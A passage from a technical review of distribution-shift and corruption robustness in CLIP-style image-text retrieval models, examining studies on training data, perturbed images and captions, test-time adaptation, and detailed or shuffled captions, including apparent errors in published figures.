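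Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness without training on language, using YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with captions. They trained one network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

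The other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also found little support. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the size of the training set is an unlikely explanation. Contrastive training on ImageNet images produced little or no gain in effective robustness. Over a hundred variations of the prompts produced only the kind of gain that comes from mixing in random answers. Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied training set.

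The evidence is strong for the models in the study, but these were far weaker than OpenAI's. The best model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. These experiments would not have shown an effect of language that emerges only at much larger scale.

More varied training data doesn't always make a model more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources and found that no source produced the most robust model on every test. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Models trained on an equal mixture of YFCC and LAION, a large public collection of web images with their text, were less robust on each test than models trained on whichever of the two sources was better for that test. Using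 all 30 million images from both sources instead of 15 million didn't change this.

### Choosing the in-distribution test

If training data explains the advantage, ImageNet may be the wrong clean test for a model trained on other data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the order reversed when the clean test was made from held-out YFCC images.

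Both results have the same cause. When a clean test doesn't match a model's training data, the model does relatively badly on it. This lowers the model's expected score on the shifted test, which makes its actual score there look impressive.

Shi and colleagues therefore use two clean tests, one for each training source. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the expected shifted accuracy is

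expit[w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b]

which replaces the fitted line with a plane. They fitted it to 103 models for the comparison with YFCC and 107 for the comparison with LAION, including models trained on mixtures with ImageNet. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four shifted tests.

| Models | ImageNet as the only clean test | Two clean tests |
|---|---|---|
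| Trained on ImageNet (YFCC comparison) | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet (LAION comparison) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Existing OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

When a second clean test is added, the apparent advantage of the web-trained models almost disappears. For ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, fitting a plane instead of a line raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 98%, far more than one extra parameter would normally achieve by chance among 107 models. The existing OpenCLIP models, which are larger, are a stronger check because they played no part in the fit. Their advantage averages 1.30 points, but on ImageNet-R it is 7.49 points, down from 39.80 with one clean test.

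Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers, which is true by their measure. The accuracies haven't changed, though, so a model trained on LAION is still the better choice for recognising sketches. If training on web images makes a model better at both web photographs and sketches, a baseline that includes web photographs will already account for the improvement on sketches, and the measure won't count it as robustness. The study is therefore best read as support for Fang and colleagues' explanation that the gain comes from the data and that CLIP's training method adds little.

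The approach also requires knowing what every model was trained on. That excludes OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is private, and any newer retrieval model whose developers name only some of their sources.

### Training without drawings and paintings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested zero-shot performance in the strictest sense by removing a whole style of image from the training data. They started with about 200 million LAION images and labelled a sample by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct, which yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from the LAION images. They also removed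 images of the wrong style from the test sets.

The table shows how the same small CLIP model, trained from scratch on several sets of 57 million images, performed on the cleaned tests, as average accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
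| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The two mixtures restored the lost accuracy by adding only clear renditions, so the gap was not caused by the photographs-only set also lacking the random sample's ambiguous images. The ratio between the photographs-only and random-sample scores stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

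An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well on sketches and art. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, so CLIP could still learn the style from millions of other drawings and paintings.

CLIP may still generalise to some extent. The score of 17.81% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On shifted tests made of photographs, such as ObjectNet, the photographs-only model matched the effective robustness of models trained on ordinary LAION samples. Renditions in the training data explain much of CLIP's success on renditions, but not its results on unusual photographs.

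### What carries over to retrieval

All these experiments measure classification. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) also examines retrieval, comparing ImageNet accuracy with Recall@5 on COCO and Flickr30k for 84 zero-shot CLIP models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had higher recall, in both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. Models trained on OpenAI's private data deviated slightly from the trend for LAION models, but the amount of training data didn't shift the trend.

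Four models with ConvNeXt (convolutional) image encoders had much lower recall than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, which shows that high ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee good retrieval. Their developers had trained them on crops that always kept at least 90% of the image. Tu and colleagues suggest that these crops varied too little in scale and context for the models to learn to represent a whole scene well. They didn't test this by retraining the models with more varied crops, so it remains a plausible guess.

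This correlation is between clean tests of two different tasks, so it doesn't show how well retrieval holds up when the images or captions change. Adapting CLIP to a retrieval dataset seems to have a similar effect to adapting it to ImageNet, since fine-tuning on COCO helped much less on Qiu and colleagues' perturbed images than on clean ones.

A retrieval version of effective robustness would need many reference models with a wide range of clean scores. All models would have to search the same galleries, and the clean and shifted galleries should have the same size and number of captions per image. Each combination of retrieval direction and K would need its own fitted line, because log-odds apply to a single success rate and RSUM is the sum of six. Researchers would also have to check that a line fits, because Shi and colleagues note that the linear pattern can fail for some corruptions,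 and blur and noise are among the most common perturbations in retrieval tests.

A rough calculation shows how such a measure would work, using the text-to-image Recall@1 scores from the earlier table of leading models. It treats COCO as the clean test and Flickr30k as the shifted one, and fits the line to the three CLIP-style encoders (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder).

| Model | COCO | Flickr30k, expected | Flickr30k, actual | Difference in points |
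|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage Multimodal 3.5 | 58.1 | 86.5 | 89.9 | +3.4 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 62.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 58.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 | −2.3 |
| WeMM-Embedding 9B | 64.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | −2.6 |
| WeMM-Embedding 4B | 63.5 | 89.8 | 87.0 | −2.8 |

Three reference models are far too few, and the galleries differ in size, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by robustness. The figures also depend on which models are in the reference group. Fitting the line to all eight models would reduce the larger WeMM model's deficit from 2.6 points to 1.6.

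Even with a good reference group, negative effective robustness could have two causes. The model might perform poorly on unfamiliar datasets, or it might have trained on data that resembles COCO, which would raise its clean score and therefore its expected score on Flickr30k. Shi and colleagues' remedy would be to add a clean test that matches each model's training data. Such a test is easier to build for retrieval than for classification, because held-out image-text pairs can serve as queries and labelled matches, so nobody has to assign classes. But web text is often vague. A caption such as "our holiday" fits thousands of pictures, so the test would contain even more unlabelled matches than COCO.

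## Corrupted images and misspelt captions

Collecting new photographs and captions for a robustness test is expensive, so researchers often corrupt the images and captions in an existing test set. The original labels still apply as long as a person could match each image to its caption. Qiu and colleagues did this with COCO and Flickr30k, and several later studies have reused their perturbations.

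### The perturbations and the models

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Image: noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Image: blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Image: weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Image: digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Image: style | Repainting in the style of another picture |
| Caption: characters | Neighbouring key, scanning error, random insertion, replacement, swap, deletion |
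| Caption: words | Synonym replacement, added synonym, swap, deletion, added punctuation |
| Caption: sentence | Formal, casual, passive, active, translation into German and back |

The 17 image perturbations each have five severity levels, which makes 85 image conditions. Their settings come from ImageNet-C, a standard corruption test for classifiers. JPEG quality, for example, falls from 25 at the mildest level to 7 at the most severe. The character and word changes to captions also have five levels each, and the sentence changes have one each, which makes 60 caption conditions.

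The study tests five models in seven versions. CLIP and TCL, a close relative of ALBEF, appear both zero-shot and fine-tuned on the test dataset, while ViLT, ALBEF and BLIP appear only fine-tuned. The table gives each version's percentage drop in RSUM, averaged over all perturbations of each kind.

| Model | Flickr30k images | COCO images | Flickr30k captions | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
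| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2 | 22.1 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 9.2 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 21.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 | 11.6 |

### Zoom blur and typing errors

On COCO, zoom blur is the worst image change for six of the seven versions. It cuts zero-shot TCL's RSUM by 63%, from 477.2 to 177.3. On Flickr30k, it is the worst for only three, as pixelation does more damage to both versions of TCL and repainting to both versions of CLIP. Frosted-glass blur and brightness are usually the mildest changes, and each lowers zero-shot CLIP's RSUM on COCO by less than 1%.

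The amount of change to the picture alone doesn't explain why zoom blur is the worst corruption. Qiu and colleagues measured how much of an image's structure survives each corruption, on a scale where 1 means no alteration. At the highest severity, zoom blur scores 0.36 and Gaussian noise 0.19, yet every model performs better on the noisy images.

Among the caption changes, neighbouring-key errors and random replacements lower scores the most for nearly every model. Neighbouring-key errors cut BLIP's RSUM on COCO by 17%. Scanning errors, such as "app1es" for "apples", cut it by 7%, and no sentence rewrite cuts it by more than 2.4%. Misspellings probably lower scores more because they break words into fragments that rarely appeared together in the text encoder's training data.

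The paper concludes that models are more sensitive to damaged images than to damaged captions. The averages support this for every model version except zero-shot CLIP, but the result depends on which perturbations are averaged. Five of the 16 caption changes are sentence rewrites that barely affect performance. With the six character errors alone, BLIP's average drop on COCO is 14%, compared with 11.2% for damaged images.

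### Two models called the most robust

The paper first describes zero-shot CLIP as more robust than the other models to image perturbations on both datasets. It then says BLIP has the smallest relative drop for both images and captions on both datasets. These claims conflict, and the table only partly supports either. CLIP has the smallest drop on Flickr30k images and ties with BLIP on COCO images. BLIP has the smallest drop on captions in both datasets but ranks fourth on Flickr30k images.

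Of the seven models, zero-shot CLIP is the most robust to corrupted Flickr30k images but the least robust to corrupted COCO captions, where its score drops by 13.4%. Part of that drop seems to come from an experimental fault. CLIP's RSUMs on COCO all lie between 285.4 and 286.4 under the six character errors, whereas on Flickr30k they range from 431.8 to 478.2. Fine-tuned CLIP's COCO scores vary just as little, while BLIP's vary by 50 points. Perhaps all six runs used the same damaged captions. The fault probably doesn't explain why zero-shot CLIP ranks last, because its average drop on COCO captions excluding the character errors is 5.0%, still the largest of the seven, followed by ViLT's at 4.4%.

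The comparison also mixes zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning changes the drop as much as the choice of model does. Fine-tuning reduces TCL's drop on Flickr30k images from 24.2% to 10.0%. It increases CLIP's drop on images and reduces it on captions. Comparing zero-shot CLIP with fine-tuned BLIP therefore can't show which design or training method is more robust. The only zero-shot models compared are CLIP and TCL, and CLIP has the smaller drop in three of the four columns.

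Qiu and colleagues suggest that CLIP benefits from its large training set and BLIP from learning to generate captions, but they don't test either idea. They also recommend adding a loss that compares images with images and texts with texts, because TCL, which has one, is more robust than ALBEF on visual reasoning. The retrieval results don't support this advice, since ALBEF's drop is smaller than fine-tuned TCL's in all four columns. The visual reasoning comparison may also be unreliable, because it uses the ALBEF scores that looked faulty earlier.

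### When a damaged caption no longer identifies its image

A drop in recall shows a weakness in the model only if the damaged caption still matches the labelled image. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a separate sentence encoder to compare each damaged caption with the original. If the similarity is below a threshold, they damage the original again, up to 100 times, and discard the caption if no attempt passes. This filter also makes the test milder, because it keeps only errors that have little effect on the sentence encoder's output.

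In one of their own examples, spelling errors turn "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" into "An orange metal towl strainer fillet with apples". The errors remove the word "bowl" and change "filled" to "fillet", a cut of fish or meat. The caption probably still identifies its photograph, since few of COCO's 5,000 test images are likely to show apples in an orange metal strainer. The casual rewrite of the same sentence, "An orange metal bowl is filled with apples", has no spelling errors but omits the strainer. If the gallery also held a picture of apples in an ordinary orange bowl, that picture would fit the rewrite better than the labelled one.

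A damaged caption stops identifying its image when another picture in the gallery fits it at least as well, which depends on the gallery as much as on the caption. Changing one letter turns "a cat on a bed" into "a car on a bed", but this hardly matters unless the gallery contains a picture of a toy car on a bed. In a gallery with dozens of tennis pictures, a caption can lose the only word that distinguishes its image from the others and still be very similar to the original. The similarity between the original and damaged captions therefore doesn't measure whether the damaged one still identifies its image.

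The human check also tests only whether a caption fits its image, not whether it distinguishes that image from others. Ten volunteers each judged 5,000 damaged pairs from COCO and accepted 99% of them as still matching. A caption such as "a dog" would pass this check even though it fits every picture of a dog. Every pair had also matched before it was damaged, so a volunteer who always said yes would have accepted 100%. A better check would show people the damaged caption with the labelled image and the images most similar to it, and count how often they chose the labelled one. Their success rate would be a reasonable ceiling for the models.

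Another result suggests that typing errors remove information. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues apply BERT-Attack, which searches for word substitutions that mislead a model. It lowers ALBEF's RSUM on COCO from 504.5 to 431.8, while random neighbouring-key errors lower it to 404.5. Random errors would be unlikely to lower the score more than a deliberate attack if both preserved the meaning equally well.

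### How shifted queries move

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Modal Retrieval with Query Shift*, propose a geometric explanation for part of the loss. When queries come from unfamiliar data, their vectors bunch together and their centre moves away from the gallery's. Let z̄ be the mean of the N query vectors zᵢ, and ḡ the mean of the gallery vectors. The two quantities are

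spread = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖

gap = ‖z̄ − ḡ‖

A short calculation shows why bunching hurts. The score of a gallery item g for a query z splits into two parts:

z · g = z̄ · g + (z − z̄) · g

The part z̄ · g is the same for every query, so it always favours the same gallery items, the hubs described earlier. Only (z − z̄) · g depends on the query. If blur shrinks the distances between queries, this part shrinks too, and the shared part has more influence on the rankings. Doubling each query's distance from z̄ doubles the weight of the query-specific part. Normalising the vector afterwards divides all of that query's scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect their order.

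Li and colleagues tried such adjustments with a pre-trained BLIP model on undamaged COCO. Spreading the queries out improved retrieval. Narrowing the gap helped up to a point and then made retrieval worse, so the best gap is greater than zero.

Without training the model, they also doubled the distances of corrupted query vectors from the centre and moved the gap towards an estimate of its normal size. For corrupted image queries, Recall@1 rose from 45.0% to 52.7% on COCO and from 60.6% to 69.4% on Flickr30k. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the positions of the query vectors changed.

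### Adapting a model while it is in use

Their full method, TCR, is a form of test-time adaptation, which updates a model on incoming queries without any labels. It processes queries in batches of 64:

1. Find the nearest gallery item for each query, and use only these items as candidates when computing the losses.
2. Select the 30% of query-candidate pairs that look most like familiar data, meaning that the two vectors are close together but far from their respective centres.
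3. Use these pairs to estimate the normal gap and to set a limit on how uncertain a match may be.
4. Adjust the normalisation layers of the query encoder to spread the queries out, restore the normal gap and make the more certain matches more certain still. Matches beyond the limit don't count.

The gallery encoder stays fixed, so a search system wouldn't have to encode its whole collection again.

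The table gives Recall@1 in per cent at the highest severity, averaged over 16 image or 15 caption perturbations. The queries are damaged images in image-to-text retrieval and damaged captions in text-to-image retrieval. The rival column shows the best of five existing adaptation methods.

| Test | BLIP model | No adaptation | Best rival | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, damaged images | ViT-B/16 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 59.1 |
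| COCO, damaged images | ViT-L/16 | 51.8 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
| Flickr30k, damaged images | ViT-B/16 | 60.6 | 65.2 | 72.4 |
| Flickr30k, damaged images | ViT-L/16 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 76.8 |
| COCO, damaged captions | ViT-B/16 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| COCO, damaged captions | ViT-L/16 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| Flickr30k, damaged captions | ViT-B/16 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| Flickr30k, damaged captions | ViT-L/16 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.2 |

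TCR adds between 9 and 14 points for damaged images but at most 1.6 for damaged captions. One of the largest gains is on COCO images with zoom blur, where the smaller model improves from 8.4% to 32.2%. On captions with randomly replaced letters, the same model improves only from 9.4% to 11.8%, although it scores 56.8% on captions in the active voice. TCR moves the vectors, which can undo a shift that many inputs share but can't recover a word lost to misspelling. Rewording a sentence does little damage, so there is little for TCR to repair.

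These aren't zero-shot results, because the researchers first fine-tuned BLIP on undamaged COCO or Flickr30k. Each test applies one perturbation at one severity to all the queries, so the whole batch tends to move in the same direction. Queries to a real search engine would mix sharp photographs, blurred ones and several kinds of typing error.

*Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* (Li, Yang and Peng, 2025) extends TCR to a mix of queries from several domains. It found that ordinary adaptation to such queries can work against what the model learned in pre-training. Its method, REST, compares each proposed update with one that represents the model's original knowledge and removes any part that conflicts.

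### Damaged queries and damaged galleries

TCR's tests corrupt only the queries, whereas Qiu and colleagues corrupt every image or every caption in the test set, so the corrupted items are the queries in one retrieval direction and the gallery in the other. RSUM adds the recall scores from both directions.

Scores tend to drop more when the queries are damaged than when the gallery is. In the earlier COCO Recall@1 figures, zero-shot CLIP's relative drop was twice as large when the damaged images were the queries as when they formed the gallery. For captions with neighbouring-key errors, BLIP's drop is about 33% when the captions are the queries and 22% when they are the gallery, again using the scores with added punctuation as the baseline in place of clean ones. The any-match rule may explain some of the caption result, because it gives each image query five chances of success. It can't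 explain the image result, because there the drop was larger for image queries, which the rule helps.

One reason may be that blur shifts every image vector by roughly the same vector d. When a blurred image is the query, each caption g's score then changes by d · g, which differs between captions, so their order can change. When the query is a caption t and the whole gallery is blurred, every image's score changes by the same amount, t · d, so the order stays the same, apart from small effects of normalisation. Real blur also erases details, which harms retrieval in both directions. BLIP's drops for damaged images are nearly equal in the two directions, so a common displacement can't be the main cause for every model.

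Damaging every image in the gallery equally is also unrealistic. If only some of the photographs in a collection are blurred, the blur would raise or lower their scores as a group, and a caption query could rank them all too high or too low. A test with uniform blur would miss this effect.

*Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (2025) tests corruption only in the images being searched, which come from ImageNet-C. A baseline that searches with text alone loses 6.3% at the lowest severity and 30.9% at the highest. The paper's own method, which also uses a diffusion model and a vision encoder, loses 3.9% and 23.5%. The queries are categories, which are easier to retrieve than one particular photograph because any image of the right category is correct.

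Li and colleagues use "query-gallery shift" for cases in which both the queries and the gallery differ from the model's training data. They test it through zero-shot retrieval in the usual sense, applying pre-trained models directly to other collections. TCR raises average Recall@1 across six test sets and both retrieval directions from 62.1% to 67.0% for BLIP, but only from 54.1% to 55.9% for CLIP. Repositioning the queries therefore recovers little for zero-shot CLIP on natural data.

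### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The newer benchmark *SPARC* (2026) reuses all 85 image conditions and 60 caption conditions but applies them only to the queries, searches a complete and undamaged gallery, and reports image-to-text and text-to-image results separately. But it keeps the original image-caption labels, so a caption that no longer identifies its image still counts against the model.

*SnapBench* (2026) tests 16 retrieval models, both dual encoders and embedding models built on multimodal language models. Each query combines a photograph with a typed question, and the benchmark damages one or both. For dual encoders, the combined score is half the image similarity plus half the text similarity, so a photograph too blurred to recognise keeps half the weight even when the question is clear. The newer embedding models combine the two inputs inside the network, but the benchmark doesn't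 retune them for damaged inputs either.

*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) also applies the approach to video. It combines 12 video perturbations with 15 of Qiu and colleagues' caption perturbations, and distinguishes shifts in the queries alone from shifts in both the queries and the items being searched.

### Artificial damage and natural differences

None of these studies shows that a model that copes well with artificial blur will also cope well with a naturally different collection. Qiu and colleagues use only synthetic changes and leave natural shifts to future work. Li and colleagues test both, but they use fine-tuned BLIP models for the corruption tests and pre-trained ones for the tests on other collections, so their results can't show whether the models that resist corruption best also transfer best.

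Robustness to one kind of artificial damage doesn't reliably predict robustness even to another kind. The seven versions in Qiu and colleagues' study form 21 pairs. When the versions are ranked by relative drop, eight of those pairs are in opposite orders for COCO images and COCO captions, and one is tied. The rankings agree more when the same image perturbations are applied to Flickr30k and COCO, with four pairs in opposite orders and one tied.

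In image classification, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CLIP was more robust than ordinary classifiers to natural shifts but not to synthetic changes. Retrieval may behave differently, but we can't safely assume that it does.

A direct test would run the same zero-shot models on artificially blurred photographs and on photographs that were blurred when taken, with galleries of equal size. For captions, it would use real misspelt searches instead of random letter changes. People often misspell words in predictable ways, so a model's web training text may include "accomodation" thousands of times but never "towl strainer fillet".

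## Caption detail and word order

A correctly spelt caption can still fail as a query if it is too vague to single out one picture, or if its words are so scrambled that they no longer show which object is next to, behind or on top of another. Researchers have tested both problems by adding detail to captions and by shuffling their words.

### More detailed captions and larger galleries

COCO has many captions like "a woman standing on a sidewalk", which fit dozens of photographs. Chen, Yao and Jin (2023) argue in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Cross-modal Image-text Retrieval* that such captions make poor test items, and that the images in the usual galleries differ so much that a model can find the right one without using fine details. They therefore rebuilt both standard test sets as fine-grained versions, MS-COCO-FG (COCO-FG for short) and Flickr30k-FG.

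Pictures added from a pool of 120,000 unlabelled COCO images were meant to make the galleries harder. For each test image, CLIP ViT-B/32 selected the nine most similar pictures by comparing candidates with the image and its captions. After duplicates were removed, the COCO gallery had grown from 5,000 to 31,244 images and the Flickr30k gallery from 1,000 to 6,867.

They rewrote the captions in four steps:

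1. Search with each caption using CLIP ViT-B/32, and treat the caption as too vague if the right image doesn't rank first.
2. Have VinVL, an image-captioning model, add a detail by completing a prompt such as "it is" or "the man wears".
3. Merge the caption and the new detail into one sentence with GPT-2, an early language model.
4. Have students correct the result. About 40% of a sample of 100 new captions contained minor errors.

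Between these steps, they discarded any new text that matched the image less well than the original, according to a CLIP-based score. The process changed 11,050 COCO captions and 2,156 Flickr30k captions, just under half of each test set. The rewritten COCO captions grew from 10.2 to 12.6 words on average and had twice as many adjectives. In one, "a double decker bus" became "a green and white double decker bus".

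The larger galleries lowered text-to-image recall for all five models that Chen and colleagues tested, and adding similar images lowered it more than adding the same number of random ones. Some of the added images are probably unlabelled matches. The new captions raised recall. With the larger COCO gallery, they raised text-to-image Recall@1 for X-VLM, the best of the five models, from 38.8% to 44.5%, and its image-to-text Recall@1 from 81.0% to 84.2%.

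Some of CLIP's improvement on these datasets comes from how they were made. The rewritten captions are ones on which CLIP had failed, and the new versions were selected using a CLIP-based score. The other models' gains are better evidence that the added detail helps.

### How much the detail helps zero-shot models

Hendriksen and colleagues tested four dual encoders on the original and FG versions of both datasets, without fine-tuning. Besides CLIP and GroupViT, they used ALIGN, a Google model trained on noisy web data, and AltCLIP, a version of CLIP with a multilingual text encoder. They describe only the captions of the FG datasets and use the standard test splits, so they seem to have paired the rewritten captions with the usual images, not the larger galleries.

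They report that the more detailed captions raise Recall@1, in relative terms, by an average of 16.23% for text-to-image retrieval and 6.44% for image-to-text retrieval. The table gives the text-to-image scores in per cent.

| Model | COCO | COCO-FG | Relative gain | Flickr30k | Flickr30k-FG | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 22.93 | 25.60 | 12% | 35.56 | 39.80 | 12% |
| AltCLIP | 22.47 | 25.45 | 13% | 33.06 | 37.10 | 12% |
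| CLIP | 16.15 | 16.15 | 0% | 19.30 | 24.92 | 29% |
| GroupViT | 8.29 | 9.58 | 16% | 8.36 | 8.92 | 7% |

The average gain is only 2.7 percentage points. Image-to-text retrieval probably gains less because one good caption is enough under the any-match rule, so making the vaguer ones more specific often changes nothing.

The relative gains in the table average about 12.5% rather than the reported 16.23%. Most of the difference comes from CLIP on COCO. CLIP's Recall@1 and Recall@5 are the same on COCO and COCO-FG to two decimal places, which is unlikely given that 44% of the queries changed. If CLIP had gained 28% on COCO, close to its gain on Flickr30k, the COCO average would match the published one. Somebody probably copied the COCO figures into the COCO-FG row. GroupViT's image-to-text scores at K = 5 and K = 10 are also identical on the two datasets.

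Hendriksen and colleagues also report far lower scores for CLIP than other studies do. Their Recall@1 on COCO is 16.2% for text-to-image retrieval and 33.7% for image-to-text retrieval. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports 30.1% and 50.3% with CLIP ViT-B/32. On Flickr30k, the two studies' text-to-image scores are 19.3% and 59.1%, respectively.

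Larger galleries, if the study used them, could explain the low text-to-image scores but not the low image-to-text scores, because Chen and colleagues added images but no captions. Something else in the setup must have lowered CLIP's results. Still, the finding that detail helps doesn't depend on CLIP, since ALIGN, AltCLIP and all five of Chen and colleagues' models gain on both datasets.

### Shuffled captions and the weakest model

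The study also applies 13 perturbations to the captions. Five rearrange words, two replace nouns or adjectives with synonyms, two add an empty phrase such as "and true is true", and four introduce typing errors. The table shows the effect of shuffling all the words in each caption. Each score is the sum of text-to-image Recall@1, @5 and @10, with a maximum of 300, and the last four columns give the relative drops.

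| Model | COCO, clean sum | COCO, shuffled sum | COCO drop | COCO-FG drop | Flickr30k drop | Flickr30k-FG drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 116.09 | 85.78 | 26% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| AltCLIP | 115.22 | 88.41 | 23% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| CLIP | 91.32 | 41.24 | 55% | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| GroupViT | 52.78 | 41.94 | 21% | 22% | 11% | 20% |

GroupViT has the smallest relative drop on COCO, so by this measure the weakest model is the most robust. But ALIGN scores much higher on shuffled captions than GroupViT does on intact ones. GroupViT's sum is far above the 0.3 that a random ranking would get, so its small drop isn't a floor effect. Perhaps GroupViT succeeds mostly on easy captions, where a single word such as "giraffe" is enough in any position.

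CLIP's 55% drop on COCO is probably wrong. Its sum is 41.2 under full shuffling but only 26.1 to 31.2 under the four milder kinds, such as moving groups of three words around. On the other three datasets, full shuffling hurts CLIP the most, as expected. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same five kinds of shuffling on COCO and also found full shuffling the worst for CLIP. A fault in some or all of the shuffled CLIP runs on COCO seems more likely than a real advantage for fully shuffled sentences.

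The tables also contain a labelling error. The table of clean scores gives Flickr30k-FG sums of 178.00 for ALIGN and 168.72 for AltCLIP, but the table of perturbed scores swaps them. It seems to swap the two models' perturbed scores too. If only the clean sums were swapped, adding an empty phrase would cut ALIGN's sum by 8% and raise AltCLIP's by 3%. If both sets of scores were swapped, it would cut each model's sum by about 3%, much as it does for ALIGN on the original Flickr30k. The drops above assume that both sets were swapped. In the printed tables, extra detail seems to make ALIGN more robust to shuffling on Flickr30k and AltCLIP less so, but after the correction it makes almost no difference to either.

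### A conclusion that changed between versions

In an early version of the study, *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective* (2024), the researchers concluded that perturbations lower performance less on the more detailed datasets. They also wrote that the relative drops were consistent across models and datasets, and inferred that the benchmarks were at fault.

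That inference would be weak even if the drops were consistent, because four dual encoders trained in similar ways could easily share a weakness and then lose similar amounts on any reasonable test. The published drops are also inconsistent, ranging from 21% to 55% for full shuffling on COCO.

The published version makes a narrower claim. It finds smaller drops on COCO-FG than on COCO, but on Flickr30k-FG the drops are smaller than on Flickr30k for only 5 of the 13 perturbations. Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that Flickr30k's captions were already detailed enough. Those captions average 12.3 words and 1.14 adjectives, while even COCO-FG's average only 11.5 words and 1.05 adjectives.

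If detail reduces the effect of shuffling a caption, the drops should be smaller on the original Flickr30k than on COCO-FG. However, ALIGN's drop is larger on Flickr30k (26% against 22%), and AltCLIP's is about the same on both. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the two datasets contain different pictures.

The COCO result holds for two of the four models. The paper reports eight rows of perturbed scores per model because it combines the results for typing errors, for synonyms and for empty phrases. ALIGN and AltCLIP have smaller relative drops on COCO-FG than on COCO in all eight rows. ALIGN's average drop falls from 12.4% to 8.9%, and AltCLIP's falls from 12.2% to 10.7%. GroupViT's average drop rises from 11.4% to 11.8%. CLIP's apparent improvement depends on the doubtful COCO runs and on a clean COCO-FG score that was probably copied.

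Part of AltCLIP's improvement on COCO-FG comes from dividing the drop by a higher clean score. Full shuffling lowers AltCLIP's score by 26.8 points on COCO and 27.2 on COCO-FG, so in absolute terms the model is no more robust on COCO-FG.

The evidence that full shuffling does more damage than the other changes is stronger. Full shuffling produces the lowest sum in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, all except CLIP on COCO and GroupViT on Flickr30k. The study can't support a ranking of the models by robustness. It also provides no evidence about current systems, because all four models date from 2021 or 2022.

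### Does word order matter for retrieval?

Hendriksen and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier work, in which shuffling the words hardly affected retrieval. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do describe the loss as marginal for most models. They argue that image-text models often treat a caption as an unordered "bag of words". They say standard retrieval tests don't reveal this because models can do well on them without using word order.

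The drops in their appendix are larger than that description suggests. The table gives text-to-image Recall@1 in per cent, before and after shuffling all the words. BLIP and X-VLM are fine-tuned on the dataset they are tested on, while CLIP is zero-shot.

| Model | COCO, original | COCO, shuffled | Relative drop | Flickr30k, original | Flickr30k, shuffled | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
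| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 32% | 59.1 | 42.3 | 28% |
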